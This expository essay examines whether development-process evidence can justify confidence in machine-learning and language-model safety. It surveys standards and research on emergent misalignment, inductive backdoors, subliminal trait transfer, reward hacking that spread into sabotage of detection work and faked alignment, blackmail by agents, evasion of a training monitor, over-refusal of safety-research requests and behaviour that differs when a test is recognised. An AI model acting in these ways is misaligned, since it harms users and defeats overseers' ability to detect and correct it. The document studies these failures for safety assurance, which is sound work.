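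Now suppose that every label is correct and everyone followed the written procedure, but none of the photographs shows a person crouching. A truck fails to brake for a worker kneeling to pick up a box. The company built the network as it intended, but the network is still inadequate. The car industry calls this a functional insufficiency. According to Simkin (2021), the road vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise because a specification is insufficient or because the electronics that implement it do not perform well enough. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), likewise separates output insufficiencies from systematic errors and random hardware errors.

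An insufficiency can still be traced to a mistake in the process if a competent reviewer could have named what was missing. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men supplied 93.6 per cent of the training data, although hospitals would use the model for both sexes. The developers should have required data balanced between the sexes, which a reviewer can check before training starts.

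Training can also produce unwanted behaviour from data that meet every requirement anyone had reason to write. Suppose the company fine-tunes a language model on correct answers to drivers' questions, and the model then starts giving reckless medical advice. A reviewer could read every training answer without finding a mistake. This is an unwanted generalisation, in which the model learns something nobody intended from acceptable examples. It is hard to separate from insufficiency, because with hindsight somebody can always write the missing requirement. In practice, the distinction depends on whether a reviewer had any reason to ask for that requirement beforehand.

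All of these would be systematic failures under IEC 61508, but the argument from process applies only to those that careful work would have prevented or exposed.

Some generalisation is unavoidable, since no data set covers every input. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the data as a machine learning component's specification, and as always incomplete. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that the response to an input between training examples should lie between their labels. This assumption can fail even for simple tasks. Engineers found that one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Smoothness is at least a reasonable hope for a photograph of a person halfway between two familiar poses, but it is much harder to say what lies between a request for Python code and a question about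 politics.

### Process evidence in standards for machine learning

*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' unchanged adoption of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, explains that the choice of training data, together with the loss function, replaces a formal specification. Engineers therefore have no individual statement to which they could trace a particular behaviour. They also cannot test safety measures one by one, since data added to reduce one risk may weaken the measures against another.

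An annex reviews the techniques of IEC 61508 and considers which still apply. Coding standards suit the libraries that carry out a model's arithmetic but are very difficult to apply to the model itself. Tracing system requirements forward to software requirements is difficult for a different reason. If a company wants a model to detect every pedestrian on the road, for example, someone has to define all the forms a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair.

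TR 5469 describes two ways to gain confidence in a trained model. Engineers can analyse the model until people understand its behaviour, or they can judge it indirectly from how it was developed. The first is generally harder. For the second, engineers check that the data cover every dangerous scenario in the hazard analysis, include reasonable variations of each, and are large and diverse enough. They also check that the model's results stay stable under small changes in the input. TR 5469 acknowledges that even well-designed data do not guarantee the intended behaviour. It also offers the rule of thumb that "what is not in the data cannot be learned." This rule suits a network that recognises pedestrians, but recent experiments on language models are hard to reconcile with it.

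A technical report only gives information. ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, to succeed the technical report. BSI, the British standards body, lists the same scope for both and notes that the specification includes specific details on machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples of application, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

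AMLAS, a method developed by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, gives process evidence a limited role. Engineers first turn a requirement for the whole system into requirements for the model. For a car approaching a crossing, the model might have to locate a feature within 5 pixels of its true position and detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. The engineers then use these to set requirements for the data, such as camera positions like those on the real car. They log how they gathered the data and why they chose each setting, then verify the model on data that the development team has never seen.

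In the resulting safety argument, the verification results support the claim that the model meets its requirements. Claims about data and learning are made at "assurance claim points", where a sceptical reader might ask why the verification should be trusted. Hawkins and Kelly proposed the same division between primary evidence and backing for ordinary software. According to Hawkins and colleagues, good data make it possible to create a model that meets the requirements, but cannot guarantee that the developers have done so. ISO's August 2024 draft of the road vehicle document also includes assurance claim points.

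Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, expresses safety as a contract. For every input *i*,

*A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)),

where *A* is a set of assumptions about operating conditions, *M*(*i*) is the system's output, and *G* is what the developer guarantees about that output. Engineers cannot check every input, so they have to infer from evidence that violations are rare enough. Burton traces a failure through a chain of causes. A limitation in the training data or the network's structure leaves an insufficiency in the model. A particular input then triggers an error, which becomes a failure if nothing later in the system compensates for it.

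Burton sorts evidence into four categories by where it bears on this chain: measured failure rates of the whole system, measurements of specific weaknesses in the model, measures that catch errors during operation, and measures taken at design time, such as criteria for selecting training data. Most process records concern design time. In his scheme, engineers validate design-time measures by testing the model and the system, so a record of well-chosen data is a reason to expect good test results but does not replace them.

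Both methods were designed for supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers. The maker of a pedestrian detector can write down *A* and *G* with some effort. Developers of a general-purpose language model can do so only for narrow claims, and they would also need to know which parts of the training data are relevant to each guarantee.

### Insecure code and malicious answers

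In February 2025 Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security vulnerabilities that the users had not asked for. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, some of which expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrowly flawed data.

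The frequency of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards for interesting behaviour, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions they had registered in advance. Comparisons in the original study, summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), show that the flaw mattered, since fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the data presented as educational.

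A process reviewer could have identified one mistake, since a coding assistant's training data should not contain undisclosed vulnerabilities. But the reviewer would have predicted vulnerable code, not threats against humanity, because coding standards don't connect the two. The educational comparison also makes the mistake hard to state as a rule. A tool that scans for vulnerable code would reject both data sets, although only one caused the broader harm. That harm seems to come from pairing a trusting user's request with a damaging answer.

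*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to other subjects. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Fine-tuning on correct advice in the same fields did not cause misalignment. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so a reviewer might need medical or mechanical expertise to notice the errors.

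The researchers saw the same pattern in reinforcement learning when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward gives the training algorithm very little information, only one number per attempt, so they infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has an internal representation of it.

These data sets are extreme, and more ordinary data had weaker effects. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, the effect depended on the proportion of incorrect answers. Data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. The results show that a narrow flaw can have broad effects, but they don't show that a few bad examples will corrupt a whole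 model.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure code experiment on 12 models with publicly downloadable weights, and fine-tuned a second copy of each on secure code for comparison. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion weights, showed the effect in both training runs. One test asked the models to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone they trusted betrayed them. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 fine-tuned on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun, while the version fine-tuned on secure code said it would end the friendship.

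The misalignment appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the coding skill by step 8 of 40, the last point when its alignment was statistically no worse than its twin's. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could avoid the misalignment by stopping early and still keep at least 90 per cent of the skill. They therefore call emergent misalignment an avoidable result of overtraining.

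A process reviewer could name training past step 8 as a second mistake. But the training was a single pass through 5,400 examples, which few engineers would have considered too much. Before the experiment, the reviewer could not have used any ordinary rule of good practice to choose step 8 as the stopping point.

### Harmless facts that change a persona

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues went further by using data that contained nothing false or malicious. They fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved on other subjects as if it were in the nineteenth century, for instance by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. A reviewer could have checked every name against an old bird guide and found no error.

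Another data set contained 90 facts about a person's life and tastes, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. Each fact was harmless and did not identify anyone, but together they matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. When fine-tuned on them, the model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. A reviewer who approves examples one at a time would pass all 90. To find the flaw, a developer would have to review the examples together, which might reveal that they describe Hitler.

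The same researchers also trained a model on the benevolent goals of the protective robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's robot. They call this an inductive backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. The fine-tuning examples contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, and the model could connect them only because it had learned about the films in pretraining.

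In this case, a mistake is hard to find at any single step. Few reviewers would remove the plots of popular films from the pretraining data or object to examples of a robot protecting people, but the unwanted behaviour depends on both. TR 5469's advice to match the data to the hazard analysis would have helped only if someone had already listed the year 1984 as a hazard.

### Traits that pass through numbers

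In the bird and Hitler experiments, an imaginative reviewer could see what the examples had in common. Cloud and colleagues (2025) used examples without even that clue. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their set-up. Researchers prompt one model, the teacher, to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on those continuations. The continuations do not mention the trait, but the student sometimes acquires it anyway and names cats as its favourite animal.

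In one experiment of this kind by Cloud and colleagues, a student model chose owls in about 60 per cent of its answers, up from about 12 per cent. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They did not see the effect when the teacher and student came from base models with different starting weights.

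A short calculation suggests why the starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change *d*, which gives the teacher its trait. On some input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how much each output changes with each weight. If the student learns to copy the teacher by reducing half the squared difference, one step of gradient descent changes its weights by

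Δ = η*J*ᵀ*Jd*,

where η is the step size. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the change by *d*:

*d*ᵀΔ = η‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0.

The result is never negative, so a small step cannot take the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, whatever the input is, even a list of numbers. If the two models start from unrelated weights, their outputs no longer differ by *Jd*, and the argument fails. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general theorem along these lines, which shows that a trait can pass between models this way, but not that any particular trait will become strong enough to notice.

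A reviewer could not identify a mistake by reading the numbers, but could find one in records showing which model produced them, what prompt it received and which base model it shared with the student. A rule against training on the output of a related model with unwanted traits is easy to write, but it helps only if the developer knows that the model has those traits.

Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a smaller open model, and another group found it in a version of Google's Gemma. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights. If that is right, a reviewer could question the choice to use LoRA.

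### Reward hacking and the wording of a prompt

The experiments described so far used small data sets that researchers had built for the purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a study that more closely resembled how companies train their models. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting a flaw in a task or its grader instead of doing the task. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks with flaws that a model could exploit.

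The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in ways training had not rewarded, including cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12 per cent of attempts.

A process reviewer could easily identify the initial mistake, which was a grader that accepted fake solutions. This is an ordinary systematic fault that engineers can find in the code and repair. But the researchers could also change its consequences without repairing it, using a technique called inoculation prompting. In some runs, they changed the training prompt to tell the model that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

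One explanation is that the prompt changes what a model learns from cheating. If the instructions forbid cheating, a model that cheats is learning to disregard its instructions, and it may do so in other situations. If the instructions permit cheating, the model can learn the same trick without becoming generally disobedient. This explanation also fits the finding that training on insecure code is harmless when the code is presented in an educational setting.

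Inoculation prompting has also worked with small fine-tuning data sets. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Tan and colleagues in which the technique reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. However, suitable prompts could still bring back much of the unwanted behaviour.

In inoculation prompting, a line in the training material that permits cheating looks like a mistake, and a conscientious reviewer might delete it and make the model worse. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a similar problem with monitoring. In one test, the company's training monitor failed to flag a reward hack because an inoculation prompt had described that behaviour as permissible.

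Other evidence suggests that not every reward hack has such broad effects. Wang and colleagues trained a model to exploit real coding tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Anthropic also reports that small modifications to its production training have not readily led to coherent or subtle misalignment. It gives this finding limited weight for newer models because the models in the November study were much less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, the model the risk report assesses.

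### Anthropic's classification of sources

In the same report, Anthropic sorts the ways a developer might accidentally train a misaligned model by whether they leave signs in the post-training data. Post-training is all training after pretraining, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

| Source of misalignment | How it arises | Example | Detectable in post-training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
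| Direct | Training rewards the same bad behaviour that later appears in use | A model learns to write code that merely satisfies the tests, and does so for users | Yes |
| Emergent | Training rewards one kind of bad behaviour, which generalises to another | Insecure code leads to malicious answers | Yes |
| Pretraining | Post-training does not sufficiently suppress behaviour learned in pretraining | Blackmail by Claude models acting as agents | No |
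| Proxy | Examples look harmless individually but are biased or unbalanced together | Excessive refusals; inductive backdoors | No |
| Deceptive alignment | The model reasons undetectably towards bad ends and deliberately produces harmless-looking data | None given | No |

The traceability premise holds for direct misalignment much as it does for software, because someone built a task that rewarded the wrong behaviour and the model learned it. Emergent misalignment also starts from a visible flaw, but that flaw is a poor guide to the eventual harm. An assessor who finds a few insecure programs in the data cannot tell from them alone whether the model will write bad code, threaten its users or do neither.

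The sources of misalignment that Anthropic considers undetectable in post-training data pose different problems for a reviewer. Proxy misalignment is closest to a functional insufficiency, because better balanced data may fix it once someone notices the imbalance. In pretraining misalignment, later training failed to suppress something, and the later data may contain no sign of that omission. Deceptive alignment would make the records unreliable, because the model would be shaping the evidence that reviewers examine.

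Subliminal learning does not fit neatly into this scheme. As in proxy misalignment, each example looks harmless, but the number sequences need not show any bias that a person could recognise. A classification based on what reviewers can detect in the data also leaves out what they could learn from knowing where the data came from.

Anthropic expects pretraining and proxy misalignment to be less severe than the other sources, at least at current levels of capability. It reasons that bad habits picked up by accident are unlikely to add up to a consistent, covert strategy. Lower severity would not make the behaviour any easier to trace.

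The report also describes a case from actual development, in which Claude Mythos Preview occasionally took concerning actions to get around obstacles to completing its tasks. Anthropic attributes this mainly to accidental misgeneralisation, of a kind it would not expect to see directly in training. It also thinks that hacks rewarded in training may have played some part, that the training tasks did not cover enough of the relevant situations, and that errors in building those tasks may have contributed.

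### Whether better knowledge could restore the premise

A defender of the traceability premise can reply that all these effects have causes. Models trained on secure code did not become malicious, and a student model did not pick up its teacher's preference for certain animals when the two had different base models. If changing the data changes the behaviour, the data contributed to the cause. On this view, the premise fails only for now, because engineers have not yet learned which features of training matter. Software engineers also had to learn from failures before they could write down which practices to avoid.

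Research on mechanisms gives this reply some support. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into many simpler features, and selected the features whose activity had risen most. One corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Fine-tuning on bad advice about cars could therefore lead a model to suggest robbing a bank because it strengthens a general character that could produce both.

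*Follow the Gradient* (2026) tries to trace a model's harmful outputs back to individual training examples. For each insecure program in the training data, the researchers calculate the direction in which it would push the model's weights. They then test whether that direction aligns with the one they calculate from the model's later harmful outputs. If the method proves reliable, investigators could use it much as engineers trace a truck's failure back to a line of its design.

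Developers have traced some unwanted behaviour to its source. Anthropic found that one of its models was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Its researchers showed that some stylistic features of prompts were causing the refusals, and traced this to an imbalance between training data sets on agent safety. They corrected the imbalance without adding any examples of safety research. The blackmail by Claude models was a harder problem, and Anthropic took several months to develop remedies. Such work can also improve later reviews. Anthropic's training monitor reliably detected the data sets that earlier papers had used to cause emergent misalignment.

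Unwanted behaviour has causes, but that alone does not show that it comes from mistakes in the development process. All of a model's behaviour, good or bad, depends on its data, weights and training algorithm. The argument from process is meant to justify confidence in a new product, so it requires causes that a reviewer can recognise as mistakes before anyone has seen the harm. An explanation found afterwards helps to repair the current model, but it supports confidence in the next one only if the developer can turn it into a rule that separates dangerous training from safe training. Being able to forecast such effects from the data would support that confidence more strongly.

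Some rules of this kind now exist. A developer can exclude answers that quietly harm the user, fix graders that reward cheating, record which model generated each data set, and check for misalignment at intermediate points in fine-tuning. An assessor can reasonably give credit for evidence that a developer did these things, but the credit should cover only the failures that the rules address, since none of them would have led a reviewer to reject the old bird names as training data.

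The list of known causes is also still growing. Schreiber and Goldstein cite studies that produced emergent misalignment with medical, legal and security data, with reward hacking that involved no harmful content, and with metaphorical language in the training data. Engineers may be working through a limited set of causes, or the set may be very large. The published examples are not enough to tell which, because researchers choose what to investigate and tend to report surprising results.

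These discoveries are also hard to turn into general rules because the same training data can affect models differently. A counter that resets on every good reading will behave the same way in any truck controller that uses it, so a lesson from one product carries over to the next. But when Schreiber and Goldstein tested the insecure code data on 12 open models, it had a consistent effect on only two, including DeepSeek-V3.1. A reviewer who knew only the result for one of the other ten could have approved the data for DeepSeek-V3.1.

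## Whether checks before release catch unwanted behaviour

The detection premise could hold even if nobody can name every cause of unwanted behaviour in advance, as long as developers' checks caught that behaviour before release. A developer can examine the data before training and test the model afterwards. Research published in 2025 and 2026 suggests that both checks predict a model's dispositions better than guessing, but not well enough to support a strong claim about them. The evidence is better for claims about what a model does not know.

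### Forecasting misalignment from training data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI systems can predict the effects of fine-tuning on a data set by reading it. Each system received the data set, a description of the model and one failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). It estimated the probability that fine-tuning on the data would meaningfully increase that failure. The researchers compared this forecast with what happened when they trained the model.

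Their benchmark covers 17 target models, 32 data sets and 16 failure modes. Ten of the data sets each display one failure in one subject, such as financial advice that presents guesses as certainties. An AI model wrote these examples, and the researchers kept only those that contained the flaw but that a safety monitor did not flag. Six more data sets contain accurate, harmless questions and answers. The other 16 come from Dolci and UltraChat, two public collections of training conversations. Six of those are clean, and bad examples make up between 10 and 50 per cent of each of the other ten.

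To measure a failure mode, the researchers ask the model 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each. One of the four answers to each question is misaligned. In a question about sycophancy, for instance, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned answer praises the idea. A failure counts as having emerged if the model chooses misaligned answers significantly more often after fine-tuning, and if the increase exceeds

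τ = μ + *K*σ.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that six harmless data sets cause in the same model. The researchers chose *K* for each model so that harmless training would cross the threshold no more than about 5 per cent of the time.

The test of forecasters used the five most capable models and nine data sets held back from the forecasters' training. This gave 426 combinations of model, data set and failure mode, and the failure emerged in 95 of them.

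The main score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a random case where the failure emerged than to a random case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The failure emerged in 95 cases and did not emerge in 331, which gives 31,445 pairs with one case of each kind. A forecaster that scores 0.8 ranks about 25,000 of those pairs correctly.

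Frontier models did poorly when the researchers only showed them 100 training examples and asked for a probability. The 17 models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The target models scored 0.45 when they forecast their own behaviour. Some forecasters scored 0.72 to 0.76 when they could also see how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data.

Chen and colleagues got their best results by dividing the task into parts. One AI model samples between 100 and 200 of the 1,000 training examples and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. Another reads the report and scores how coherently the data push a model towards each failure mode. The forecaster then uses four signals:

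- *F*, how often this failure mode emerged in earlier training runs;
- *C*, how coherently the data push towards this failure mode;
- *S*, the highest coherence score for any failure mode, which indicates how broadly the data may corrupt a model;
- *M*, how often the target model already chooses the misaligned answer.

Each signal is expressed in standard deviations above or below its average in the forecaster's training data. A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning a weighted sum into a probability, combines them:

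*z* = −1.97 + 0.96*F* − 0.50*C* + 2.40*S* − 0.19*M*, probability = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

A case that is average on all four signals gets a probability of about 12 per cent. If *C* and *S* are both one standard deviation higher, the probability rises to about 48 per cent. *C* has a negative weight because it is almost perfectly correlated with *S* and the regression uses one to correct the other, not because coherent bad data are safer. The forecaster works just as well without *C*.

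This forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.80 and was well calibrated: failures emerged about as often as it predicted. When the researchers rebalanced the test so that the failure had emerged in half the cases, it classified 69.7 per cent of cases correctly. If it is equally accurate for failures that emerge and those that don't, a forecast of no problem lowers the chance that a given failure will emerge from 22 per cent, the average in the test, to about 11 per cent. That is useful to a developer choosing between data sets, but it is not enough to support an assessor's claim of safety.

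Much of the score comes from knowing which failures are common. Even a version that does not use the data reaches 0.74. Reading the data matters more for predicting which of several data sets will cause a particular failure, where it raises the score from 0.70 to 0.80.

The forecaster mostly rates data sets and gives little information about how a particular model will respond to one, because three of its four signals are the same for every model. Yet Chen and colleagues estimated that the combination of model and data set accounted for up to 40 per cent of the variation in whether a failure emerged, although this figure includes noise. Schreiber and Goldstein had seen the same problem with insecure code.

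The results are also limited to supervised fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 example answers. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for reinforcement learning, pretraining or the much larger data sets that frontier developers use. The forecaster needs a list of failure modes, so it cannot predict a behaviour missing from the list.

### Removing the examples a forecast identifies

A forecast would be more useful if it showed a developer which examples to remove. Chen and colleagues gave the forecaster's signals to an AI classifier and asked it to find bad examples in a mixed data set. Some of these showed sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The classifier found 21 per cent of the sandbagging examples with the signals and 2 per cent without them. Rewording the instructions raised the figure without signals to 9 per cent.

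The researchers then used the forecasts to remove 244 of 1,000 ordinary UltraChat conversations. On the multiple-choice test, this reduced the misalignment caused by fine-tuning in all four models, but three of the reductions were tiny. For GPT-4.1, deleting 244 conversations at random worked better. Filtering made a clearer difference when the researchers had planted sycophantic examples in a tenth of the data, reducing the added misalignment by 26 per cent in one model and 59 per cent in another.

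The result was less certain in open-ended conversations. Each version of GPT-4.1 went through 1,500 audits, in which an AI auditor talked to it for up to 30 turns and another model rated how concerning its responses were from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 2.82, the version trained on all the data 2.95 and the version trained on the filtered data 2.91. The difference between the last two is too small to distinguish from chance. A better multiple-choice score after filtering is therefore little evidence that users will notice any improvement.

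### Looking inside the model before training

Data may contain patterns that no reader can see, as the experiments on number sequences showed. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, therefore examine how a model represents the data internally. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers run the untrained model (the one that has not yet learned from the new data) on every training example and record the activations at the last token. They average these over all *n* examples:

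*h* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ)/*n*.

They then ask the same model test questions and add a multiple of this average to its activations *a* as it answers:

*a*′ = *a* + *c* · *h*.

If the model's answers change, the researchers predict a similar change after training. The method does not alter any weights, and in their comparisons it took roughly a tenth to a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning.

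They tried it on data that seemed unrelated to a hidden preference, such as a liking for pandas. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o had found nothing suspicious in it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Hidden preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
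| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK were close. The method correctly predicted more interest in Reagan but did not indicate that he would become the answer nearly every time. It predicted that New York City would become a more common answer, but training almost eliminated it.

The researchers also tested for unsafe responses, which Qwen3-14B gave 40.75 per cent of the time before training. The method correctly predicted that this rate would rise with all four data sets tested. But it also predicted that two sets of ordinary instructions would raise the rate most and two sets of computer code would raise it least, and the reverse happened. A developer who used the predictions to choose the safest data would have chosen wrongly.

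These figures may also overstate how well the method works. The best value of *c* varies between models and tasks, and Wang, Xu and colleagues reported the best result from values between 0 and 8. A developer making a real forecast would not yet have a trained model to test those values on.

Persona vectors, which researchers introduced in 2025, offer a more specific check. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to find one. Researchers prompt a model to behave in an evil way, for example, and then in a harmless way. Another model checks that the responses are coherent and display the intended trait. The researchers average the activations for each set of responses and subtract:

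*v* = *h*(evil) − *h*(harmless).

Adding *v* to the activations makes the model behave worse. Engineers can measure how far a training example, or a partly trained model, moves along *v*. They use these measurements to filter data and watch for unwanted traits during fine-tuning.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights, after only 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and these early vectors still changed the behaviour of the finished assistant. A vector may therefore remain useful throughout training, which makes the check more practical. However, if the model could already express an evil character before post-training began, a reviewer will not find the origin of that character in the post-training data.

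A persona vector covers only the trait it was built for, and the standard method does not find a vector for every trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports traits for which the method found no vector in a model, although one could be recovered using a related fine-tuned model. A failed extraction therefore does not show that the model lacks the trait.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) look for unwanted traits in preference data without naming them first. Each example in the data pairs a response that training should encourage with one it should discourage. They use a sparse autoencoder to look for internal features that differ significantly between the encouraged and discouraged responses. A person then decides which of those differences the model should not learn.

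The researchers found that training on the preference part of Dolci, a data set that developers already use, made a model easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its safeguards, than it had been before that stage. They also planted traits such as overconfidence in 5 per cent of a data set, which was enough for a model to learn them. They then removed much of the effect by changing the data, the prompts, the activations or the reward. A record of such a review is evidence that a developer looked for hidden lessons in the data, but it does not show how many the developer missed, because outside the planted tests nobody knows how many there were.

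### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Data review supports a stronger conclusion when the concern is what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For safety, they measured the models' knowledge of related facts that are fairly harmless in themselves.

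An AI model first listed key terms from 24,453 specialist papers. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining data. The strictest filter deleted all of these documents. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to restore harmless documents. The word search and classifier together used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

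The filtered models did no better than chance at the relevant biology when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and their other abilities showed no clear loss. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models were much more resistant to this than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Attackers can usually undo those safeguards within a few hundred steps.

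A record of omitted data is good evidence of which specific facts a model has not learned, because such facts come from few sources. The result of a laboratory experiment may appear in only a handful of papers, and a model trained on none of them has to guess it. TR 5469's rule that a model cannot learn what is not in its data is close to true for these facts.

Checking the training data is a poor guide to a model's dispositions. A model can learn about deceit from novels, news reports and court cases, and no developer could remove every example without removing much of human writing. Models can also develop broad bad behaviour from data that never display it, as emergent misalignment shows. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works better on knowledge than on dispositions, which would explain why other groups had less success when they filtered out toxic and harmful text. After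 safety training, some of those filtered models were easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers hypothesise that a model may need to know what bad behaviour looks like to learn to avoid it.

Testers can also check more rigorously for missing knowledge than for deception. If a model had merely learned to hide a fact, a little fine-tuning would probably bring it back, so slow relearning is evidence that the fact was absent. There is no equally simple test for deception, because fine-tuning a model to deceive would make it deceptive whether or not it already was.

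The filtered models still did well on an open-book test, in which they could read a scientific abstract containing the answer. A model that can search the web may therefore help with a task even though its weights contain none of the relevant facts. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, protected against open-book access on its own, but no defence the researchers tried withstood open-book access combined with fine-tuning.

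A filter can also miss text it is meant to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models learn effectively from short passages inside longer documents. A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents can catch these passages only by deleting much harmless text. The record should state what the filter found and how often it errs, since a list of deleted documents does not show that the rest were free of unwanted text.

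A filter applied to one stage of training also doesn't cover later stages. O'Brien and colleagues added false information about dangerous biology to the training data, expecting it to make the filtered models less knowledgeable. The models' scores often went up instead, perhaps because they had learned to guess better on that kind of question. The models were also small and fairly weak, so the experiments cannot rule out that a much more capable model could work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it had learned.

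Several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful text from pretraining data by August 2025, when O'Brien and colleagues published their study. But the study found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result, so outside assessors would have had little information for judging the filtering.

### Testing the finished model

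Tests of a finished model can find unwanted behaviour whatever its cause, but they don't necessarily predict what users will encounter. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used real conversations to check the results of OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a standard evaluation built from user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They tested whether the evaluation correctly predicted if a type of disallowed content, such as sexual material, would become more or less common with a new model. Among types whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it gave the right direction 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

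A simple alternative, simulated deployment, did much better. The researchers took a representative sample of conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then counted the bad replies. This method predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time for the same types of content, and 84 per cent of the time when the researchers included misaligned actions such as deceiving users about tool use.

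Part of the difference may come from models recognising tests. The researchers had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour as coming from real use or from an evaluation. It classified at least 98.9 per cent of records from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5 per cent of real conversations. It classified simulated deployments as tests about as rarely as real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good score on that test is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

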